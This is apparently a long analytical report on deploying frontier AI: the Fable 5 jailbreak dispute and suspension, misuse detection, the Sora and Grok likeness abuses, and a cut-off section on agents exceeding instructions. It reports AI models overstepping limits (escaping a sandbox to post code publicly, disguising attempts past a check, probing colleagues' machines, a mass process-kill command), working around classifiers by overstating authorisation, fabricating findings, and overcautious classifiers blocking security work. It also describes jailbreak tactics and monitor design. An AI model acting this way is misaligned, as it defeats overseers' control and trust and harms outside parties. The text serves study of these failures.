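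Anthropic mentioned this progress towards a universal jailbreak in its launch post, so it released Fable 5 knowing that skilled people could get past the safeguards for some dangerous requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, says that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That fits the UK result only if breaking them means carrying out a complete attack.

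Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports thousands of hours of testing in total by the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own staff, none of which found a universal jailbreak. The public bounty contributed about 1,000 of those hours. If a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 had been as hard to find as the one in 2025, a search of that length would have missed it about three times in four. Anthropic did not claim that none existed, but it wanted to make any that remained so slow and costly to find that it could detect and stop attackers before they did much harm.

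A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the US government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release.

### Three days on sale

Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and published screenshots of answers on subjects including hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that the hacker had overcome the model's own reluctance to answer, a familiar weakness of nearly all language models, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst dangers. The company said some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general, public information. It added that a wider review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous content.

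Outsiders had no access to the records behind that review, but the two kinds of safeguard do differ. If a model refuses a question and later answers it, one safeguard has failed, and a classifier can still block the answer if it is dangerous enough.

Users objected more strongly to a restriction that Anthropic had imposed on purpose. The 319-page system card disclosed that Fable 5 would give weaker help with building advanced AI models without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling" and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected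 that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same kind of research it was hindering elsewhere.

Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and made the limits visible. Since then, such requests have gone to an Opus model, as requests about hacking do. Critics learned of the limits by reading the system card, though the episode is sometimes cited as an example of users correcting a company within hours. Use alone would probably not have revealed the limits, because the few people who received a weaker answer could not tell that Anthropic had weakened it. If Anthropic had published the system card a week before the model, critics could have raised the same objections before anyone received a secretly weakened answer.

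Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon had little commercial reason to exaggerate, since it sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed with US officials his concerns about advanced models in general.

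At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order that used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Defenders who used Mythos 5 lost access too, although a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards offered them nothing new because Mythos 5 already did the work the bypass made possible.

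### Two accounts of the same bypass

Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the order. Administration officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. The government had reportedly told Anthropic that this launch would be the first test of a new executive order on AI, and officials thought the company had not taken their request for repairs seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call had included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

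Anthropic described a much smaller problem. In its statement on the day of the order, it said it had seen the bypass used to identify a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, also discusses the exploit code, which the first statement had not mentioned. By then the company had tested other models on the same material, and several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the far less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

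This is a sensible test of how much the Amazon researchers gained from the bypass. It is less informative about what an attacker could have gained, because a method that works on easy vulnerabilities may also work on difficult ones. Anthropic wrote that the bypass exposed no ability unique to its Mythos models. Showing that weaker models could do everything in the report does not prove this. Someone would also have to test whether the safeguards hold when the bypass is applied to vulnerabilities that only a Mythos model can find.

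Anthropic was judging its own product a few weeks after filing confidentially to sell shares. The government was in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. An outside opinion is therefore valuable, though few people were in a position to give one.

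Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon findings and wrote, "It's not a jailbreak." According to *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026), she said the findings showed abilities that defenders need, and that the order had hurt national security. She knows the field well, but Anthropic had shown her the paper. Her wording also goes further than Anthropic's, since the company called the finding a bypass of its safeguards. She and Anthropic agree on the more important point, that the bypass gave little help to attackers.

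The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, is part of the department that issued the order, so its view would carry weight with both sides. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is Anthropic's summary of their view, and extraordinarily strong safeguards could still have a vulnerability.

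The dispute's outcome also somewhat favours Anthropic's account. Officials lifted the order after the company trained a classifier against the behaviour in the report. If six companies had really opened the model's full hacking abilities, a fix for one behaviour would probably not have satisfied officials. However, the Commerce Department did not say it had been wrong. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick refers to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risks that a controlled product reaches people who should not have it. His letter, seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, records Anthropic's promises to work with the government on protocols for current and future models and to report malicious activity. It also reserves the right to restore the restrictions.

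### What the repair cost

Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on June 26 and to Fable 5 for the public on July 1, after 19 days. The new classifier blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of attempts. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

The classifier also blocks more harmless requests in ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 was already strict. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on its safeguards, and it had set the classifiers to stop many requests that were probably innocent, which it calls a safety margin. Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered them, but security professionals were blocked constantly. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM complaining that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post related to hacking. Matt Suiche,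 another security specialist, found that it also blocked a request to "write secure code".

A wider margin can block many more harmless requests while catching few additional attacks. Suppose, as an invented example, that one request in 100,000 comes from a real attacker, and that a classifier catches 99% of attacks and wrongly stops 1% of harmless requests. In 10 million requests, it catches 99 of 100 attacks and stops about 100,000 harmless requests, or about 1,000 for each attack caught. A stricter setting that catches 99.9% of attacks but stops 2% of harmless requests would block another 100,000 harmless requests to catch roughly one more attack. That may be justified if the attack could shut down a hospital, but not if the attacker could get the same help from a free model.

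Fable 5 turned away some people who were trying to make software safer. A count of successful jailbreaks doesn't include the harm to them, so a company under government pressure will tend to give it too little weight. A wide safety margin also leads to more reports of jailbreaks, because some bypasses then unlock only requests that the developer never considered dangerous. Anthropic thinks Amazon's finding was of this kind.

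### A scale for severity

Neither side had an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version in the first days of July (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. An assessor scores four things and adds up the scores.

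| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain over existing tools | Weaker models can do the same | Results at the level of an expert, or much faster work for experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of turning it into an attack | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
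| Ease of obtaining it | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum rating. Assessors can raise it, for example if no quick fix exists, but they cannot lower it.

By Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding, the capability gain is zero, while by the officials' account both the gain and the breadth are high. The scale doesn't settle who is right, but it shows that comparing what the bypass yields with what other available tools can do would. Two laboratories that disagreed about the result could at least repeat each other's tests.

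When a jailbreak's severity is measured by what it adds to existing tools, its score falls as those tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it before anyone else would have been serious, but one that led a model to it today would score zero, because every scanner already detects it. That makes sense for a single vulnerability. But the same rule applied to whole models lowers a jailbreak's score whenever a competitor releases a comparable model with weak safeguards, even though an attacker can do just as much harm with the jailbreak. A regulator concerned with total danger might want to act against both models.

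The draft's treatment of secrecy is also debatable. A jailbreak that only a trusted researcher knows scores low on how easily attackers can obtain it, which is fair as long as nobody else has found it. The developer usually can't be sure of that. At present the developer would also often assign the score, even though it has the most to lose from a high one. The draft covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't apply to jailbreaks that bypass the safeguards on biology.

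Anthropic promised to start countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and to have a team watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It also opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. For models that advance dangerous abilities, it offered government testers earlier and wider access to the models and their safeguards.

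### More searchers, or something only release could show

Amazon's researchers found their bypass within three days of the launch. They were professional testers at a company that already partnered with Anthropic, not ordinary users putting Fable 5 to a purpose no laboratory could have foreseen. Anthropic could have given them the finished product a week earlier, and a little more testing would probably have found the fault. Release brought in more people to look for faults, but this one could have been found without it.

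The same is true of the 2025 challenge, where paid volunteers tried to break the safeguards as users would after a release. Release does attract a wider variety of people, since developers tend to pick testers who think alike, and the prospect of fame draws some who would never sign up for a private programme. A developer can get most of this variety from an open challenge in which only the safeguards are at stake. The 2025 challenge used a model of modest ability. An open challenge with a model as capable as Fable 5 would be riskier, because a successful participant could keep the jailbreak and use it, though so could anyone who found one after a launch.

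Nobody had tested beforehand how the government would react to a jailbreak. Before the launch, Anthropic and the UK institute knew that narrow jailbreaks were possible, Anthropic had said so in public, and the US government had reportedly approved the release. Three days after the launch, the government stopped the release over one narrow jailbreak, or a broad one if the officials are right. The parties had apparently never agreed on which findings should block a launch. They could have settled that without releasing the model, using the partial jailbreak that the UK institute had already found as a test case.

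As far as is known, the jailbreak did little harm. Anthropic had not found any attack that used it, although no one has described any other search. The withdrawal did more visible damage. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, all of whom lost access for almost three weeks. Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. The withdrawal also showed that a hosted model can become unavailable within hours of an order.

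The government's unpredictability may affect later releases more than the jailbreak does. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described the government's approach as volatile and as undercutting AI safety and governance worldwide. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that laboratories might keep more models to themselves and become less willing to discuss weaknesses with officials. In late June OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited it to vetted partners. The delay gives testers more time, but if companies conclude that reporting a jailbreak can lead to a product's withdrawal, they have a reason to search less hard for jailbreaks.

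Little is public about jailbreaks of Fable 5 since its return. On June 30 Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak but expected someone to find one eventually. Reports to its HackerOne programme go to the company, so outsiders will mostly depend on Anthropic to publish them. The September system card for the successor models describes another kind of bypass. While monitoring its own staff's use, Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 itself worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The model was trying to finish its assigned task, and these and a few related cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored replies. A bounty for outside attackers is unlikely to uncover such behaviour, because it occurred without anyone attacking the model.

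## Misuse that surprised developers, and misuse that was foreseen

Much misuse needs no jailbreak, because the harm comes from the user's purpose. An advertisement for a useless medicine, for example, reads much like one for a medicine that works.

In the earlier formula, p = q × f, a developer can estimate f before release by making a harmful request many times and counting how often the model complies. It can't estimate q, the share of people who want to do harm, in the same way, because q depends on who uses the model and what they can gain. Live use is therefore a natural source of evidence about misuse. But a developer doesn't need to know q to justify blocking a request that has almost no honest purpose. Blocking it inconveniences few honest users, so it is enough to foresee that somebody will make the request. A developer that leaves such a request unblocked can't fairly call the resulting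 misuse a surprise.

### What OpenAI expected from GPT-3

OpenAI prepared mainly for disinformation when it opened its GPT-3 service in June 2020, and later for malware written with Codex. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3, many of them for other purposes. OpenAI gave two examples, spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had not anticipated some of this misuse, and had underestimated how much of the rest there would be.

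The company didn't say which kinds of misuse belonged to which group, and it published no figures for either. Spam probably belongs to the second group, since OpenAI had named automated spam as a danger when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The racist role-play is more likely to have been a surprise, though internet forum moderators might have predicted it.

OpenAI's experience with limits on text length is stronger evidence that developers learn from use. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI capped the length of the text that GPT-3 could produce. It then ran a pilot study of longer texts and found that the caps had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to believe that short posts, which make misleading material look popular, could be the greater risk.

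Testing the model could not easily have corrected that mistake, because the mistake was about how propagandists and spammers behave. The caps had also inconvenienced honest customers who wanted long texts. Still, OpenAI learned this from a small customer pilot, so the finding supports a limited release more than a wide one.

OpenAI admitted that it had taken longer to deal with some new kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. The company had to decide whether a use was forbidden before it could stop it, and people kept receiving the results in the meantime. It wrote that its internal studies of the wider effects had often left it with more questions than answers, so nobody knows how much harm the spam did.

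### From single conversations to whole accounts

Developers now search for misuse in production traffic at several levels. A safety classifier that reads one conversation at a time can miss an operation made up of many harmless-looking requests. Investigators do better if they look at all of an account's activity.

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations and flags 5% of a fraudster's conversations, since most of those look innocent. One account in 10,000 belongs to a fraudster, and every account has 400 conversations. The table shows what investigators would find among a million accounts.

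| What they review | Fraudulent | Innocent | Share that is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged conversation | 2,000 | 4 million | 0.05% |
| Accounts with at least 12 flags | 98 | 850 | 10% |

No team could read four million conversations, but a few people could examine 950 accounts and find nearly all the fraudsters. The example assumes that innocent users are all alike, but a security researcher may set off the classifier every day. A careful fraudster can also spread the work over hundreds of accounts, and then investigators have to compare conversations across accounts.

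Anthropic's Clio system ("Claude insights and observations") can make such comparisons without staff having to read millions of private conversations. *Clio* (2024) compares it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes Clio's main stages.

1. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
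2. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters, and a model summarises each cluster.
3. The system drops clusters that contain few conversations or few users, for example fewer than 50 conversations.
4. Another model grades each remaining summary from 1 to 5. A 1 means that it contains direct identifiers such as names, and a 5 that it contains only general details.

A further stage arranges the clusters in a hierarchy so that staff can browse them. Anthropic does not need to decide beforehand what to look for, which makes the method suitable for finding misuse that nobody has imagined. In 2024 Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam to influence search engines. The pattern across the accounts broke Anthropic's rules, although no single conversation did.

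Clio's privacy protections also limit what it can find. If the system drops small clusters, it will miss a person with an unusual and dangerous plan, along with other people whose requests are rare. The protections are not complete either, since *CLIOPATRA* studies how to extract private information from such summaries. To find rare misuse, a company has to look at smaller groups, which makes it easier to identify a person.

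### What the companies' threat reports show

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on the misuse they detect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) covers a large extortion operation, a scheme in which North Koreans obtained jobs by fraud, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware made with AI.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that were misusing its models. It found that most were using AI to speed up familiar methods and had not gained new abilities. In January 2025, Google's analysts had reached a similar conclusion about misuse of Gemini, but by November they had found malware that queried a language model while running.

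Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use, found in 67.3% of the accounts, was building hacking tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic concluded that the dangerous users were now distinguished by their ability to organise AI to carry out many steps of an attack, and no longer by their technical skill. These figures cover only the people Anthropic caught, and those it missed may behave differently.

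Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas:

- hacking;
- influence operations;
- surveillance;
- scams and fraud;
- biological misuse;
- development of conventional weapons;
- distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers.

None of these categories of misuse is surprising. The report's new findings are how much of the work AI now does and who can carry it out. Anthropic writes that lone criminals sustained campaigns against many victims, which would have taken many skilled people a year earlier.

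Anthropic often stopped an operation only after the attackers had done serious harm, so the word "disrupted" can also mislead. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole email from at least eight of them and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Criminals who Anthropic suspects belong to the ShinyHunters collective stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records.

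In one of the criminal cases, an attacker stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it to attack other targets for about three weeks. Such accounts are harder to investigate because they belong to honest customers with ordinary histories.

Anthropic found one case of illicit distillation and no malicious hacking on its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. It credits the safeguards on those models and may well be right, but the public could use Fable 5 for only about two of the nine months, and few organisations could use Mythos at all. Attackers who got what they wanted from weaker models also had little reason to struggle with a stricter one. Anthropic says its cases were the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, so readers can't use them to estimate how common any kind of misuse is.

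### An espionage campaign in September 2025

The most detailed public account of a single operation is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It describes how GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored, used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. By then the group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, in which the attackers had already collected login details and private data and had probably passed their access on to other teams. The company spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, warned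 the organisations affected and worked with the authorities. It disclosed the campaign publicly on November 13.

Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the practical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The attackers claimed to be security professionals doing legitimate tests, and they gave Claude small tasks that each looked acceptable on their own. This is a serious example of the weakness of checks that look at single conversations. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. A more patient group might have stayed unnoticed for much longer.

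Claude also made the attack less effective. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work, so the attackers lost time checking everything. Developers are trying to make models more honest, but a more honest model would have been more useful to these attackers unless its safeguards had improved as well.

Tests had given some warning. Anthropic wrote that its evaluations had shown hacking ability doubling in six months, and that it had also been following real attacks. It had expected attackers to make more use of this ability but was struck by how quickly they did so at scale. A closer warning came in June 2025, when it identified an operation in which a criminal used Claude in real intrusions, although people directed much more of that work.

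This kind of campaign was therefore foreseeable, and Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful work. But the tests Anthropic cites measured what Claude could do, not whether a false story could persuade it to use those abilities for attackers. Testers could have tried such a story before release, since pretending to be a security professional is an obvious tactic for an attacker.

Simply refusing the requests would not have solved the problem, because security professionals make the same ones for good reasons. Anthropic had to tell attackers from professionals by their behaviour over time, and records of actual attacks are useful for learning to do that. After the campaign, it improved its classifiers and began developing systems to detect automated attacks earlier. The strongest argument for iterative deployment in this case is that Anthropic could see the attack, since no developer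 would have had records to examine if the group had downloaded a model.

Anthropic itself asked why it continued to release models that people could misuse in this way. It answered that the same abilities are crucial for defence, and that its own investigators had used Claude to analyse the evidence. This is a good reason to give defenders the model, but a weaker one for releasing it to everyone at once. Anthropic later gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first.

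Outsiders can't verify much of the account, because Anthropic named none of the targets and alone had the records. The practice spread despite the account's lesson. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 report that every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to individuals, now used the same method. Free software that anyone can download reproduces much of that method, so attackers can still use what they have learned after a company corrects its own service.

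### Real people in Sora 2

On September 30, 2025, OpenAI launched Sora 2, which makes realistic video with sound, together with an app for sharing the results. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) called the approach "iterative deployment". The company began with limited invitations, barred users from uploading videos or realistic photographs of people, and said it would learn from how people used the system.

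OpenAI had foreseen the misuse that followed. Its *Sora System Card*, published with the first version of the model, named misuse of people's likenesses as a risk. The Sora 2 card named the risk again and said the model was not supposed to make videos of public figures from a written request, or of any real person who had not consented through a feature called "cameo".

OpenAI tested its safeguards with thousands of prompts that red-teamers had designed to get past them. It reported that the safeguards blocked 98.4% of unsafe sexual content that used a person's likeness. At that rate, if each attempt were independent, someone who tried 50 different prompts would have about a 55% chance of getting at least one such video. OpenAI published no figure for how well the system blocked non-sexual videos of real people, although its testers had examined the use of likenesses.

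OpenAI's rule that people must opt in before their likeness is used failed during the invitation-only stage. Users made videos with the face and voice of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, and he reported it to the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. On October 20, OpenAI issued a joint statement with the union, Cranston and several talent agencies. According to SAG-AFTRA (2025), OpenAI had required opt-in from the start, regretted these "unintentional generations" and had strengthened its safeguards. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also promised to deal with complaints quickly.

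Videos of the dead raised a different problem. The app reached a million downloads in less than five days, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), and people used it to depict Martin Luther King Jr. and the actor Robin Williams, among others. Some videos showed King using racist language. OpenAI paused depictions of King on October 16, after his estate complained. CP24 (2025) reported that OpenAI said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but that families should ultimately have control. From then on, estates could ask OpenAI to block a person's likeness.

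In Cranston's case, a safeguard failed. The statement about King suggests that OpenAI had deliberately been more permissive with historical figures, so the main problem in that case was the policy. More testing of the model would not have changed the policy, but OpenAI could have asked a few families of historical figures for their views before the launch.

OpenAI could easily have tested the rule about living people. If it had requested videos of 3,000 well-known people by name and the system had refused every time, it could have said with 95% confidence that fewer than about one such request in 1,000 would succeed. This test would have covered the most obvious way to break the rule, though users would still have found indirect descriptions that testers had missed.

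OpenAI took 16 days to act on King and 20 days to announce the changes that followed Cranston's complaint. In both cases the people affected found the videos and complained. AP (2026) writes that OpenAI cracked down on videos of public figures only after an outcry from family estates and the actors' union. A private person has no estate or union, and might never learn that a stranger had made a video of them. In such cases d, the chance that somebody recognises the failure, is much smaller.

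OpenAI also relaxed a restriction because of what it learned from use. It later let people upload photographs of friends and family if they declared that everyone shown had consented. OpenAI had to take the user's word for this, and it applied stricter safeguards to the resulting videos. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* (2026) dates the company's description of its rules to March 23, 2026.

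The next day, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. It wanted to narrow its focus and save computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), and Sora became unavailable on April 26. The closure was therefore a business decision rather than a rollback in response to harm. An article accompanying Field's *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (2026) noted that civil-society groups had criticised the lack of redress for people the videos had already harmed.

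### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, which Elon Musk owns along with the social network X. On December 29, 2025, X gave users a feature to alter photographs of real people by asking Grok, according to Newswav. People used it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis and sexual poses, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* dates the start of the surge to December 31, after a post by Musk.

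Outsiders measured the problem while it was happening. On January 5, the research group AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), an analysis of more than 20,000 images and 50,000 requests. Two larger estimates appeared on January 22, one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, and the other in The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes the nonprofit's method.

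| Who counted | Material | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |
| The New York Times | 4.4 million images over nine days | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images over 11 days | About 65%, or 3 million, were sexualised, including about 23,000 of children |

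The estimates differ because the researchers counted different things. The figure for children rests on roughly 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it about 20% too high or too low, and the software that sorted the images may also have made errors. An image also doesn't show whether the person in it had consented. Even with generous allowances for these uncertainties, the scale was very large.

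X limited the feature to paying users 11 days after it began, on January 9, and added technical restrictions on undressing people on January 14. The first measure reduced the number of users, but subscribers could still make such images. At the nonprofit's estimated average of about 190 sexualised images a minute, users made more than a million between the publication of AI Forensics' findings and the January 9 limit.

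The delay happened even though the company had enough information to act. Grok's images were public, so d was close to 1, and users, victims and researchers all complained within days. In the earlier calculation of harm, the time to a correction was mainly an engineering matter, but here it also depended on whether the company wanted to act.

X replied that it removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with governments and police. According to TechSpot (2026), its spokesperson said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. That rule is reasonable, but it does not address the company's own role. Without Grok, these users would have needed another tool, and Grok's account published the pictures to a large audience.

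xAI had plenty of warning. OpenAI had written about misuse of likenesses in connection with Sora, and xAI had released a "Spicy Mode" for sexual material in August 2025. Vergnolle (2026) adds in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She cites reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. In her view, the company had removed the safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

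A few staff members could have found the problem in an hour by asking Grok to undress people in a hundred photographs, with the consent of those shown. X also did not need live use to learn how many people would make such requests, because almost nobody has an honest reason to undress a stranger in a photograph. This is what the Oxford researcher Federica Fedorczyk means in *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?* by safeguards that companies must build in rather than add later. The harm fell mainly on people who had never asked Grok for anything, as we would expect from the objection about consent.

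The January 14 restrictions applied to X, and the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in photographs afterwards. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X in January but could not investigate the making of illegal images in the app, because the law did not fully cover chatbots. xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, nevertheless blocked sexualised images of real people in the app after talks with the regulator. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, citing Reuters, reported findings that Grok still made such images even when users said the people shown had not consented.

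Official consequences have come slowly. In October 2026, Ofcom said it had finished gathering evidence and would decide whether X had broken the law. The European Commission's investigation was still open on December 3. Courts are also considering unproven allegations that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material and failed to install standard safeguards.

Lawmakers acted faster than the investigators. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Enforcement depends on national authorities, and UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reported that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed theirs. On the day the ban began,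 people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular websites for undressing people in photographs.

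## Agents that exceed their instructions, and limited internal use as a test

An agent can do damage even when all its users have honest purposes. It may treat an instruction to reach a goal as permission to do whatever helps, and it has access to files, accounts and networks. Developers can look for this fault by letting their own staff use an agent before customers do. OpenAI tried this in 2026 with a model built for long tasks. That summer, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic harmed outsiders during tests, before release.

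### A model that kept trying

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry by Paul Erdős. The company had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods. When OpenAI allowed limited, monitored internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not shown.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The contest's rules ask entrants to submit their work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those rules instead. It spent about an hour finding a way out of the restricted environment that should have prevented this. Earlier models had given up at that point.

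OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by an Anthropic model that another company was testing on the same contest. The idea was useful and apparently harmed nobody, but OpenAI could not take it back, even though no outsider had ever had access to the model.

In another case, the model noticed that other systems had solved its problem and tried to get their private solutions. When an automatic check blocked the first attempt, the model disguised the next one. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the check. OpenAI's controls checked actions one at a time, and each of these looked acceptable by itself.

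OpenAI had written its tests for models that work for shorter periods, so the tests gave this model little opportunity to go wrong. Suppose each attempt to get past a restriction has a 1% chance of success. A model that gives up after one attempt gets through in 1% of tasks, while one that tries 100 times gets through in about 63%, even if it is no better at hacking. A test that ends after a few attempts would not distinguish the two.

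OpenAI paused access and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It found that its models remembered instructions less well during long tasks, and trained the model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows the full sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. According to OpenAI, models that did better on the new tests also behaved more safely in later use. This supports the developers' claim that evidence from use improves the next tests, though here the evidence came from the company's own staff.

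### What the replay left out

To check its new safeguards, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that all those they missed were of low severity. In one missed case, the model looked around its user's other computers and tried to enter some belonging to colleagues, without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had the power to stop on a shared machine. "Low-severity" understates that case, because the command did no damage only by luck, timing out before it took effect.

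The result is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the number of situations it replayed, the share of bad actions caught, the number of false alarms, or how many employees had used the model. For example, if OpenAI had replayed 20 serious incidents and the monitor had caught them all, the company could say with 95% confidence only that the monitor misses fewer than about 14% of such incidents. The replay was also an easy test, because the company had already learned from these situations what to look for. OpenAI cautions that a replayed model doesn't always attempt the same thing again.

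False alarms matter because OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately strict and has since tuned it to interrupt people less. OpenAI says it has seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since access returned. If 100 employees had each given the model two long tasks a week for six weeks, seeing no serious failures in those 1,200 tasks would still be compatible with an underlying rate of one in 400.

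thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised the company for pausing the model and for its candour. But he argued that iteration works only if it finds the underlying problem, and that a developer who patches each case as it comes up is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI did some of both. Training the model to remember its instructions addresses a cause, but the monitor assumes that the model will go on trying to get round restrictions and aims to catch it.

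### The break-in at Hugging Face

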